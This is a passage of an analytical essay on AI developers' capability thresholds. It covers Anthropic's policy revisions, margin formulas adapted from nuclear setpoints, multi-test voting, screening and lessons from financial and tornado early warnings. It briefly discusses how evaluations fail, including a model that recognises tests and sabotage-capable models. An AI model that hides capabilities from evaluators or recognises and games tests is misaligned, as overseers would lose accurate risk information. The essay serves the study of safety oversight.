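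The wording of the threshold for novel weapons has also changed. In April it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive in general. It wrote that it had meant a much larger effect and would probably revise the text. The wording it adopted in May covers only models that could substitute for the scarce experts whose absence now prevents such weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change.

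The change in wording made a substantive difference for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the new wording but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success", which is hard to distinguish from significant help. In one exercise on a crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists.

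Anthropic still took precautions that were quick to put in place after the verdict. It added classifiers that restrict frontier biology research on the public version of the model, and it began a programme to give vetted users access. It kept its existing security for the weights, though it thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model. Defences against such a state are slower and more expensive to build, and they remained unfinished.

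Some revisions have tightened thresholds. Anthropic's earlier threshold for AI research required a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Its 2026 policy replaced this with a threshold for models that have opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which Anthropic believes several of its past models would meet. But Anthropic loosened its policy on cybersecurity. According to Anterola and colleagues, its 2025 policy listed advanced cyberattacks as a possible serious risk whose exact threshold was still unclear, and the February 2026 policy dropped the category without settling where the threshold should be.

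A company can also loosen the required response without changing the threshold. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, which it activated that same month. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment widened that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general.

### The policy of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, went much further than these changes to single lines. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.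 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under the policy, Anthropic must still state whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts less weight on that determination and more on an overall assessment of risk. If it already has the necessary safeguards, it may go into less detail about whether the model crossed the threshold. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic found that its capability thresholds had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

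That explanation is credible. The expert trial, the staff survey and the wording on novel weapons all became hard to interpret just when models got close enough to the thresholds for the answer to matter. Anthropic had also deliberately set some early thresholds low, so good-faith corrections would tend to raise them.

Critics worry about how much a threshold still constrains a company that can change it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for later models. Frequent revisions also make a policy harder to rely on. Four versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between September 2023 and May 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic RSP v3.3 Takes Effect May 26, Third Update in 90 Days* lists another four between February and May 2026, and Anthropic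 issued a fifth in July.

Revisions now have legal consequences too. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that can rewrite its framework before releasing a model can avoid breaking it.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed comparison of these frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives the reasoning and relevant quotations behind each of the 780 scores.

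Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor has already adopted.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider can't tell whether a new cutoff allows more risk if nobody has stated how much the old one allowed. SaferAI found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors', which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

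The percentages depend on SaferAI's view of what makes a good framework. Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the assessment and the risk-management framework behind its criteria. The scores record whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could also behave more cautiously than its framework requires, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the scores are relevant to whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments, and even 34% is low for that purpose.

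### Telling a correction from a retreat

If companies could never change a threshold, bad thresholds would stay in place, including those worded so broadly that almost any useful model meets them. Outsiders need ways to tell whether a company is changing a threshold because it has learned something about the danger or only because the threshold is inconvenient.

One safeguard is to publish the reasons for changing a threshold before the result is known. Anthropic partly did this for novel weapons. It announced in April that it would probably revise the wording and did so in May, before the Mythos 5 card appeared, but it gave its reasons only after a model had met the literal text. A developer would do better to publish, with each threshold, the findings that would justify moving it. For the expert trial, Anthropic could have said in advance that it would lower the critical-failure threshold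 if experts showed that protocols with three such errors never work in practice.

Outside judges would help because the people who now decide mostly work for the developer. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders do test models, as when a US government centre spent a week examining Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for biological risks. But testing a model is different from deciding whether it has crossed a threshold or whether the threshold should move. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that nobody outside Anthropic checked the company's judgement on novel weapons for that later model, and that some of the evidence came from very few people, including only three experts on chemical weapons.

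A company that revises a threshold should also rescore old results under the new threshold and new results under the old one. Anthropic did some of this when it noted that its sabotage threshold would include past models. For Mythos Preview, comparing the 4.3 critical failures with the old threshold would have shown readers that the outcome depended on the revision. Such a comparison helps critics see which revisions deserve a closer look, though it doesn't prove that the new threshold is wrong. It also requires companies to keep running the old test for at least one more model.

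A published limit on acceptable risk would make it easier to judge changes to a cutoff. If the limit stays fixed and the cutoff moves because new evidence has changed the estimated link between them, the company has made a correction. If the company raises the limit, it has decided to accept more risk and should have to defend that decision publicly. A company could also apply each loosened cutoff only to models it hasn't yet tested, so that the model that prompted the change can't pass because of it.

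## Safety margins, lead time and redundant measurements

A developer that set its cutoff exactly at the dangerous level would usually respond too late. The test might score the model too low, the next model might be much more capable, and some safeguards take months to build. The cutoff should therefore be below the dangerous level by a margin that allows for error and delay. Nuclear engineers have a formal method for calculating this margin, and much of it applies to AI.

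### How engineers set a reactor's shutdown point

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when a measured quantity, such as pressure, gets too high. US regulations require the operator to choose a shutdown setting low enough that the shutdown corrects the problem before the quantity exceeds its safety limit. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard for choosing these settings, written by ISA, a professional society of automation engineers. ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) explains how engineers work back from the safety limit to the setting.

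Engineers first simulate severe accidents, including how long the instruments take to react. This gives them an analytical limit, the pressure at which the shutdown must begin to keep the peak pressure below the safety limit. The simulations normally assume accurate readings, so engineers subtract an allowance for instrument error. Suppose the safety limit is 110 units, the pressure can rise by another 6 after the shutdown begins, and the instrument may read 2 too low. The analytical limit is then 104 and the shutdown point is 102.

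ISA began work on the standard in the 1970s, after operators reported many shutdown settings that had drifted outside their permitted range. According to ISA (2006), the most common cause was too small a margin. Some operators had put the setting exactly at the permitted limit. Others had put it so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried it beyond what the instrument could measure, and the shutdown could no longer trigger. An AI tripwire can fail in a similar way. If 6% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 94%, so a cutoff of 95% will never fire.

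The current standard requires an allowance that covers 95% of errors, with 95% confidence. To set one without assuming how the errors are distributed, an engineer would need 59 independent comparisons between the reading and the true value, and would use the largest error as the allowance. Under the standard, engineers with too little data for a statistical estimate should choose an allowance they can justify and document their reasons. AI evaluators will nearly always be in that position, because they can't compare a test score with a model's true capability.

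The allowance also depends on how errors combine. Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers often take the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 3 and 4 units combine to 5 this way, rather than 7. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an instrument that may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and runs for 24 months between calibrations. The allowance for drift is 1% if the drift always goes in the same direction, but 0.5% if each six-month drift is independent of the others. Weak elicitation of an AI model's capability is like drift in one direction because it pushes every score down, so evaluators should add its full effect to the margin.

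### A margin for AI tests

The same reasoning gives a formula for an AI cutoff:

cutoff = *L* − *e* − *g*(*i* + *d*).

Here *L* is the dangerous level on a test, *e* is the largest likely measurement error, *g* is how fast scores grow, *i* is the interval between tests, and *d* is how long the response takes. The interval matters because a model can cross the cutoff the day after a test, and nobody will find out until the next one.

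Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dangerous level is 100, the measurement error is 2 points, scores grow by 15 points a year, tests take place every three months, and the response takes four months. Scores could then grow for seven months, or 8.75 points, between the last test below the cutoff and the end of the response, so the cutoff should be 100 − 2 − 8.75 = 89.25.

For example, suppose a model scores 89.2, just under the cutoff, but its true level could be 91.2. Three months later, its successor is at 94.95 and sets off the alarm. The developer finishes its safeguards four months later, when its newest model is at 99.95.

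The formula also shows which changes would help most:

| Change to the example | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 89.25 |
| Growth doubles to 30 points a year | 80.5 |
| Tests take place every month | 91.75 |
| Safeguards are ready before the alarm | 94.25 |
| Weak elicitation may hide another 5 points | 84.25 |

Here, preparing the safeguards in advance reduces the required margin more than testing three times as often does. Slow tests also increase the margin needed. An eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would add 2.3 points, unless the developer started its response before the result came in.

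Leaving the cutoff unchanged when progress speeds up is a serious mistake. If the growth rate doubles and the cutoff stays at 89.25, the 8.75-point margin that was meant to cover seven months covers only three and a half. The test interval may use up three of those months, which leaves two weeks for a response that takes four months.

Nobody knows the growth rate precisely either. METR's plausible range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If the old pace is 15 points a year, the cutoff would be about 87 at the low end of that range and 72 at the high end. A cautious developer would use the higher growth rate, as the nuclear standard uses an upper bound on error.

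A wider margin causes more false alarms. An accurately measured model that scores 89.25 is almost nine months of ordinary progress away from the dangerous level. At that score, the developer has to start preparing but doesn't have to restrict the model yet, which makes a wide margin much less burdensome.

A developer needs lead time even if it can keep a dangerous model unreleased until the safeguards are ready, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Karnofsky cites strong protection for model weights as a safeguard that can take a great deal of advance planning. People can also find better ways to use a model after its release, so its effective capability can grow without further training.

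### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

Engineers can estimate a reactor's safety limit from physics and materials tests, but no comparable experiment has established the score at which an AI model becomes dangerous. The formula allows for error and delay, but not for a badly chosen *L*. If the true dangerous level in the example were 85 instead of 100, the cutoff of 89.25 would be too high.

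Capability can also jump, because developers improve their models in discrete steps rather than at the steady rate the formula assumes. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 9 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 61 days earlier. Growth of 15 points a year would have added 2.5 points in that time. In the invented example, a 9-point jump from a true level of 91.2 would take the developer past 100 before the alarm had sounded even once.

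The margin should therefore be at least the biggest plausible step between two tested models plus the measurement error. Testing partly trained versions makes the steps smaller. Giving partial credit also helps, because a test that counts only complete successes can stay at zero until shortly before a model passes. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the simulated network attack on average, so a lower cutoff on completed steps could have given a warning two months before other models finished it.

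A reactor's protection system also acts automatically, whereas an AI company's managers have to decide to act, sometimes just before a valuable release. The time they spend deciding counts toward *d*, and a developer can shorten it by agreeing in advance on what will happen when the alarm sounds.

Nuclear practice also suggests a way to update cutoffs without letting companies set them however they like. An operator can ask the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve a programme for controlling its shutdown settings, including how it calculates them. The operator can then revise the settings without applying for a licence change each time. An AI regulator could similarly approve the margin formula and the sources for its inputs. The cutoff would then fall when growth sped up and rise when testing improved, but a company couldn't raise it just because a model had crossed it.

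### Early-warning levels in current frameworks

AI developers have adopted the idea of a margin, but they rarely put numbers on it. In its original framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run early-warning tests often enough to give notice before a model reached a dangerous threshold. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds "alert thresholds", meant to warn when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. The capability a model could gain in that interval is the growth term in the formula. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress outpaces its "safety buffer", but it doesn't state how large the buffer is.

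Google ties its tests to events instead of dates. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After later rounds of post-training, it checks whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment. This is sensible when progress comes in steps, because a test every three months could fall when nothing has changed or come after two new versions have appeared. However, it protects less well when outsiders find better ways to use an unchanged model. Google partly allows for this by testing with the extra tools and computing power it expects people to add.

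When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would need to see the calculation behind the change because it is made after a model has crossed the threshold.

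In April 2026, Google also introduced a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but less severe risks. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as AI research and misalignment. Each level has its own assessment and safeguards, so they are more than early warnings of the critical levels.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Its precautionary alarms are one way of applying them. OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to elicit a model's capability as a lower bound on what people may get from the model later. The formula's *e* should therefore allow for scores that are too low, even when repeated runs agree closely. OpenAI's practices may change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported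 in August that the company was rewriting its other main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The wait gives evaluators time to examine a model before it can speed up AI development, but two weeks is short compared with the time safeguards can take. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security, and said it would wait longer if the work was unfinished by January.

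The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry, with developers required to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each one. It suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests, but it includes no cutoffs. Perplexity could be a useful early warning because developers can track it throughout pre-training. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If those gains are large, a growth rate based on perplexity will be too low, and a safety margin based on that rate will be too small.

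### Letting several tests vote

A margin allows for the error in one test. Developers can also reduce the error by running several tests for the same danger and deciding how many must fire before they respond. Suppose three tests have independent errors, and each misses 10% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones.

If any one alarm is enough, the developer misses a dangerous model only when all three tests miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But a harmless model has to pass all three tests to avoid a false alarm, which has a probability of only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The last column of the table uses the figures from the earlier invented example, in which 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a false alarm costs $0.1 billion and a miss costs $10 billion.

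| Alarms needed | Misses | False alarms | Total cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on its own | 10% | 10% | $29.8 billion |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | $26.8 billion |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | $8.3 billion |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% | $54.3 billion |

Requiring two alarms reduces both misses and false alarms, which changing the cutoff on a single test cannot do. Even though a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm in this example, the two-of-three rule is much cheaper than responding to any one alarm. Responding to any one alarm becomes cheaper only when a miss costs more than about $44 billion, as missing a pandemic-scale danger easily could.

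Voting makes sense only for tests of the same danger. A hacking test shouldn't overrule an alarm about biological weapons.

### When the tests fail together

The 0.1% figure assumes that the tests fail independently. Safety engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that disables several protections at once. Even a small chance of such a fault can outweigh the benefit of redundancy.

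Suppose each test still misses 10% of dangerous models, but a tenth of those misses come from a cause that all three tests share. The shared cause makes all three miss the same 1% of dangerous models. Independent misses add less than 0.1 percentage points, so the any-one rule misses about 1.1%, roughly 11 times as many as when all misses were independent. The two-of-three rule's miss rate rises less, from 2.8% to 3.3%. Adding more tests with the same weakness can't bring the miss rate below 1%, but it adds false alarms.

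AI tests have several likely shared causes:

- One team may use the same prompts and tools in every test. If they are weak, every score will be too low. Google acknowledges that other people may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk.
- Safety training may teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. If evaluators don't remove this training, the model can fail every test even though it has the knowledge, which an attacker might get by working around the refusals.
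- A model that recognises one test may recognise the others.
- The tests may all rest on the same wrong idea of how an attack would happen. Three tests of laboratory skills would all miss a model whose main contribution was helping attackers buy materials without attracting attention.

False alarms can also share a cause. If the answers to three question sets leaked into a model's training data, the model may cross the threshold on all three tests, and their agreement will look like strong confirmation.

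Three question sets from the same team are therefore less useful than a combination of a question set, a trial with human participants and an attempt by outside experts using their own tools. For AI research, Google may also use evidence of how much its own models speed up its work, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does. This evidence is useful because poor prompts in a formal test wouldn't affect it, but it has the attribution problems that METR faced at Anthropic.

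Developers rarely have enough known dangerous models to measure how often separate tests miss the same one. Until they do, they should be sceptical of any very low miss rate calculated by multiplying the tests' individual error rates.

### Cheap screening and costly confirmation

Running every test on every model can be too slow and expensive. Developers can instead screen all models with a cheap test and run a more expensive one only on the models it flags. OpenAI, for example, first runs "scalable evaluations", including rule-out tests, with cutoffs chosen in advance. It then considers further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour and resource-intensive tests by outside organisations. Google similarly uses lighter versions of its early-warning tests to check that an updated model is still below a threshold.

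The developer now confirms an alarm only if a model sets off both tests. This reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. If both tests have the 10% error rates used above and fail independently, both will flag only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of dangerous models. The screen should therefore have a low cutoff, so that it catches nearly every dangerous model, and the more expensive test can then clear the harmless ones it also flags.

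Suppose a more lenient screen catches 99% of dangerous models and flags 40% of harmless ones. These are the results for the same 1,000 invented models, with the 10% error rates for the costly test:

| Procedure | Costly tests | False alarms | Misses | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly test for every model | 1,000 | 98 | 2 | $29.8 billion |
| Strict screen, then costly test | 116 | 10 | 3.8 | $39 billion |
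| Lenient screen, then costly test | 412 | 39 | 2.2 | $25.7 billion |

The strict screen saves the most testing but leads to the most harm. The lenient screen avoids more than half of the expensive tests, and its errors do the least harm overall because the false alarms it prevents outweigh the small increase in misses.

Confirmation takes time, so the developer should start a temporary response as soon as the lenient screen raises an alarm. At that point the probability of danger is 4.8%, well above the action point of 1% in this example. If the costly test then comes back clean, the probability falls to about 0.6%, and the developer can lift the restrictions.

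The wait can last for weeks. OpenAI took 25 days to move from a precautionary alarm for GPT-6 Astra to a firm conclusion. At the hypothetical growth rate of 15 points a year, a developer that waited 25 days before starting its response would need about one more point of margin, or about three more if growth were three times as fast.

Screening can also miss a dangerous model without anyone noticing, because a model that scores below the cutoff on the screening test never gets the full test. A developer should occasionally give the full test to a model that scored below the cutoff, preferably just below it, where a miss is most likely. It should also use different methods for the two stages. If weak prompts make a model score too low on the screening test, a better-designed full test can't correct the error, because the model will never take it.

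## Scoring warnings against events that happened

An AI company may never learn that its tripwire missed a dangerous model. Economists and weather forecasters can check their warnings more easily, because currency collapses and tornadoes are hard to overlook and have happened many times. They can backtest a warning rule, which means running it on past data and counting how often it would have been right.

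A fair backtest defines the event clearly, includes quiet periods as well as disasters, and uses only the data people had at the time. The last condition is easy to break. To allow for publication lags, *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles* (Alessi and Detken, 2009) delayed most data by one quarter and German house prices by four. A backtest of an AI cutoff would likewise have to use the scores testers got when a model was new, not the higher scores that better prompting might get from it today.

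### Signals and noise

*Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) introduced the method that most later work in economics builds on. The method tracks several indicators, such as exports, and sounds an alarm when one of them passes its cutoff. An alarm counts as correct if a currency crisis follows within 24 months. Kaminsky and colleagues chose the cutoffs to balance false alarms against missed crises.

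The length of the window affects the score. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, allows three years for banking crises. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) notes that an indicator may start warning five or six years ahead and keep warning until the crisis breaks out. Alarms more than three years ahead count as false, although the danger may already have been building. OpenAI's precautionary alarm for GPT-5.3-Codex came two months before another OpenAI model completed the simulated network attack. As a warning of that capability, the alarm would be correct with a six-month window and false with a one-month window.

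Each month or quarter in the record then falls into one of four groups:

| | Crisis follows within the window | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | *A* | *B* |
| **Silence** | *C* | *D* |

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the false-alarm rate by the sensitivity:

[*B*/(*B* + *D*)] / [*A*/(*A* + *C*)].

An indicator that fires at random has a ratio of 1, and a lower ratio is better. The hypothetical AI test from earlier, with a 10% false-alarm rate and 90% sensitivity, has a ratio of 0.11.

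An indicator with a low ratio can still be useless. One of Alessi and Detken's indicators, based on unexplained growth in the global money supply, gave a warning in about 1% of ordinary quarters and 9% of the quarters before a costly boom. Its ratio is therefore also about 0.11, but it missed 91% of the quarters in which it should have given a warning.

Edison extended the method in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it did fairly well at anticipating some of the crises of 1997 and 1998. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, lists its main shortcomings: it has a high rate of false alarms and cannot predict exactly when a crisis will come.

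### Stating how much each error matters

Alessi and Detken, who worked at the European Central Bank and published their final version in 2011, wanted a score that reflects what policymakers care about. Their loss function is

*L* = *θ* × (miss rate) + (1 − *θ*) × (false-alarm rate),

where *θ* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much the policymaker dislikes misses compared with false alarms. Someone with no indicator can still choose never to act, for a loss of *θ*, or always to act, for a loss of 1 − *θ*. An indicator's usefulness is the amount by which it improves on the better of those two policies:

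usefulness = min(*θ*, 1 − *θ*) − *L*.

The researchers tested 89 indicators on 18 wealthy countries. They wanted to predict costly booms, which they defined as unusually fast rises in share and property prices followed by three years in which the economy grew at least three percentage points less in total than it could have. Japan's boom of the late 1980s fell short of that threshold, with a loss of 1.7 points, but they made a judgement call and counted it as costly because it led to the country's "lost decade".

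These were the best indicators when every country had to use the same percentile as its cutoff:

| *θ* | Best indicator | Alarm rate before costly booms | Alarm rate at other times | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Global money supply | 38% | 6% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Global private credit | 82% | 32% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Global private credit | 88% | 41% | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | Economic output | 99% | 63% | 0.07 |

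Each indicator measures how far a quantity has moved from its long-run trend. The indicators helped most when the policymaker disliked the two errors about equally. A policymaker who strongly disliked one error did almost as well by ignoring the indicator and always taking the same action.

Alessi and Detken thought most central bankers had a *θ* below 0.5. A central bank that misses a boom can still cut interest rates after the crash, but one that ends a boom over a false alarm will face public anger. A developer worried about irreversible harm would tend to have a *θ* above 0.5.

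The weight *θ* depends on both the base rate and the harm from each error, so it is less extreme than it would be if it reflected only the harms. In the invented AI example, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, but only 2% of models are dangerous. The weight on misses is 0.02 × $10 billion, or $0.2 billion per model, and the weight on false alarms is 0.98 × $0.1 billion, or $0.098 billion. *θ* is therefore about 0.67, and the test with 90% sensitivity has a usefulness of 0.23. If a miss costs $138 billion instead, *θ* rises to 0.97 and usefulness falls below zero.

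### The credit gap

The best-known banking indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. It is a country's private debt as a share of its yearly output, minus the long-run trend in that share. A large positive gap means people and companies have been borrowing unusually fast.

Under the international banking rules known as Basel III, regulators use the gap as a guide to how much extra capital to ask banks to hold. The suggested amount rises in a straight line from zero at a gap of 2 percentage points to a maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so at 6 points it is 1.25%. Regulators may depart from the guide. The exact cutoff matters less with a graded response like this, since the suggested amount is barely higher at a gap of 2.1 points than at 1.9. An AI developer could similarly tighten its vetting of users in steps as a score rises.

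For its own monitoring of debt and property prices, BIS sets two cutoffs on each indicator. The lower, amber cutoff must catch at least 90% of past crises, and the higher, red cutoff at least two-thirds. Among the cutoffs that meet these published minimums, BIS picks the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio.

BIS puts the chance of a crisis after an alarm at around 50%, but warns that this figure depends heavily on the sample. It also advises against reading much into whether a country falls just above or below a cutoff, because the best cutoff can shift by a few percentage points depending on the method. It treats an alarm as a reason to examine a country more closely, much as Anthropic did with the low bars it set for Claude 3.

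It is harder for a cutoff to do well on data that nobody used to set it. Alessi and Detken chose their cutoffs on data up to 2002 and then applied them to the booms of 2005 to 2007. Their global credit indicator warned persistently, but their global money indicator, which had also been among the best in the earlier data, did not. A severe financial crisis followed, so the credit indicator seems to have been right. But they were writing in January 2009, when the crisis was well under way, and hindsight could have influenced which indicators they emphasised.

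### Fitting a cutoff to too few events

Alessi and Detken tried 19 cutoffs for each of their 89 indicators, a total of 1,691 combinations, on data with 24 costly booms. The more combinations researchers try on a small number of events, the more likely they are to find one that fits by luck.

Suppose there have been five crises, and researchers test 89 indicators that each fire at random half the time. Each indicator has a 1 in 32 chance of having fired before all five crises, so the chance that at least one of them did is 94%. That indicator would have a perfect record on past crises but would predict the next one no better than chance.

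The 24 booms came in international waves, with one peaking in 1989 and another in 2000, before the last wave in 2007. If the booms were independent, such a perfect record would almost never happen by luck. But a *global* indicator has the same value in every country, so it had only about two separate tests in the data used to set its cutoff, however many countries each wave hit.

*Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* criticises the common practice of choosing the best cutoff after seeing the outcomes. Cutoffs chosen this way partly fit noise in the sample and more often than not do worse on new data.

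Pooling more cases reduces the problem, but a shared cutoff ignores differences between the cases. BIS uses the same cutoffs for every country because no single country has had enough crises to set its own, yet the differences between countries can be large. For the global credit indicator, Alessi and Detken found that the best cutoff ranged from the 40th percentile of its past values in some countries to the 85th in others.

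AI evaluators would have to pool results from several companies and would still have very few cases. To show with 95% confidence that a tripwire misses fewer than 5% of dangerous models, they would need 59 independent dangerous models, and the tripwire would have to catch every one. If they had only ten and the tripwire caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Tornado warnings

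Weather forecasters have far more events. The United States has more than 1,200 tornadoes a year, and the National Weather Service checks its warnings against them. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, give the two main measures:

- The hit rate, which forecasters call the probability of detection, is the share of tornadoes that had a warning. It is the same as sensitivity.
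- The false-alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that no tornado followed, as opposed to the false-alarm *rate* used so far.

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, a smaller share than in the invented AI example. But forecasters can't calculate a false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that drew a warning. As Glahn (2005) points out, nobody knows how many times forecasters correctly gave no warning, because every calm afternoon in every county could count as one.

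The third measure is lead time, the number of minutes between the warning and the start of the tornado. A new generation of radar improved all three measures in the 1990s. Sutter and Simmons (2010) report in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* that the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, the average lead time rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes, and the false-alarm ratio fell from 79% to 76%. They estimate that the radars reduced expected deaths by 45%.

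Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. With the same underlying skill, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice.

In Sutter and Simmons's data, a tornado warning 6 to 10 minutes ahead was associated with 51% fewer deaths than no warning, but with more than 15 minutes' notice, deaths were higher than with no warning. The researchers think this may be an anomaly caused by a few very powerful tornadoes that forecasters saw coming. One of them struck Saragosa, Texas, in 1987 and killed 30 people despite 22 minutes' notice. The warning was correct, but it didn't reach many residents because they were watching Spanish-language television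 networks that didn't broadcast it.

False alarms are costly too. Sutter and Simmons value the time Americans spend under tornado warnings at $3 billion a year, about two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. This overstates the actual disruption, because it counts everyone in a warned county, including people who carried on as usual. Still, it shows why a narrower response can be worth as much as a more accurate alarm. In 2007 the Weather Service began warning only the area near the storm instead of whole counties. Tests suggested that this would cut the warned area by at least 70% without leaving out people at risk.

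### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

The calculations so far have assumed that the fiftieth false alarm does as much harm as the first. But if people stop responding after too many false alarms, each one also makes the next correct alarm less useful.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested whether US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 caused more casualties in places with higher false-alarm ratios, adjusting for other influences on casualties. A ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on the area and period used to calculate it. Their 2010 study, which had more control variables, found smaller increases of 10% for deaths and 9% for injuries. It covered almost 21,000 tornadoes and used each state's false-alarm ratio over the previous 12 months, for which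 a standard deviation was about 12 percentage points.

These datasets are large, but they record casualties and not whether anyone took shelter. Places with more false alarms could also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues therefore asked people, within a month of a real warning, what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter, which supports the casualty studies.

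Yet the same survey casts doubt on the idea that false alarms taught people to ignore warnings, because many people seemed not to notice them. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. The actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and their impressions did not predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the link they found.

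In four surveys covering 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to act. Much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had also found no effect.

It is plausible but not settled that false alarms increase casualties, and the cause is unclear. If the effect is real, it changes which cutoff is best. Suppose a strict cutoff detects 80% of dangers and people respond to 95% of its alarms, while a lenient one detects 95% but people respond to only 75%. People would then respond in 76% of dangerous cases under the strict cutoff and 71% under the lenient one. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that the benefit of better detection roughly equaled the harm from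 extra false alarms, so the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by moving its cutoff in either direction.

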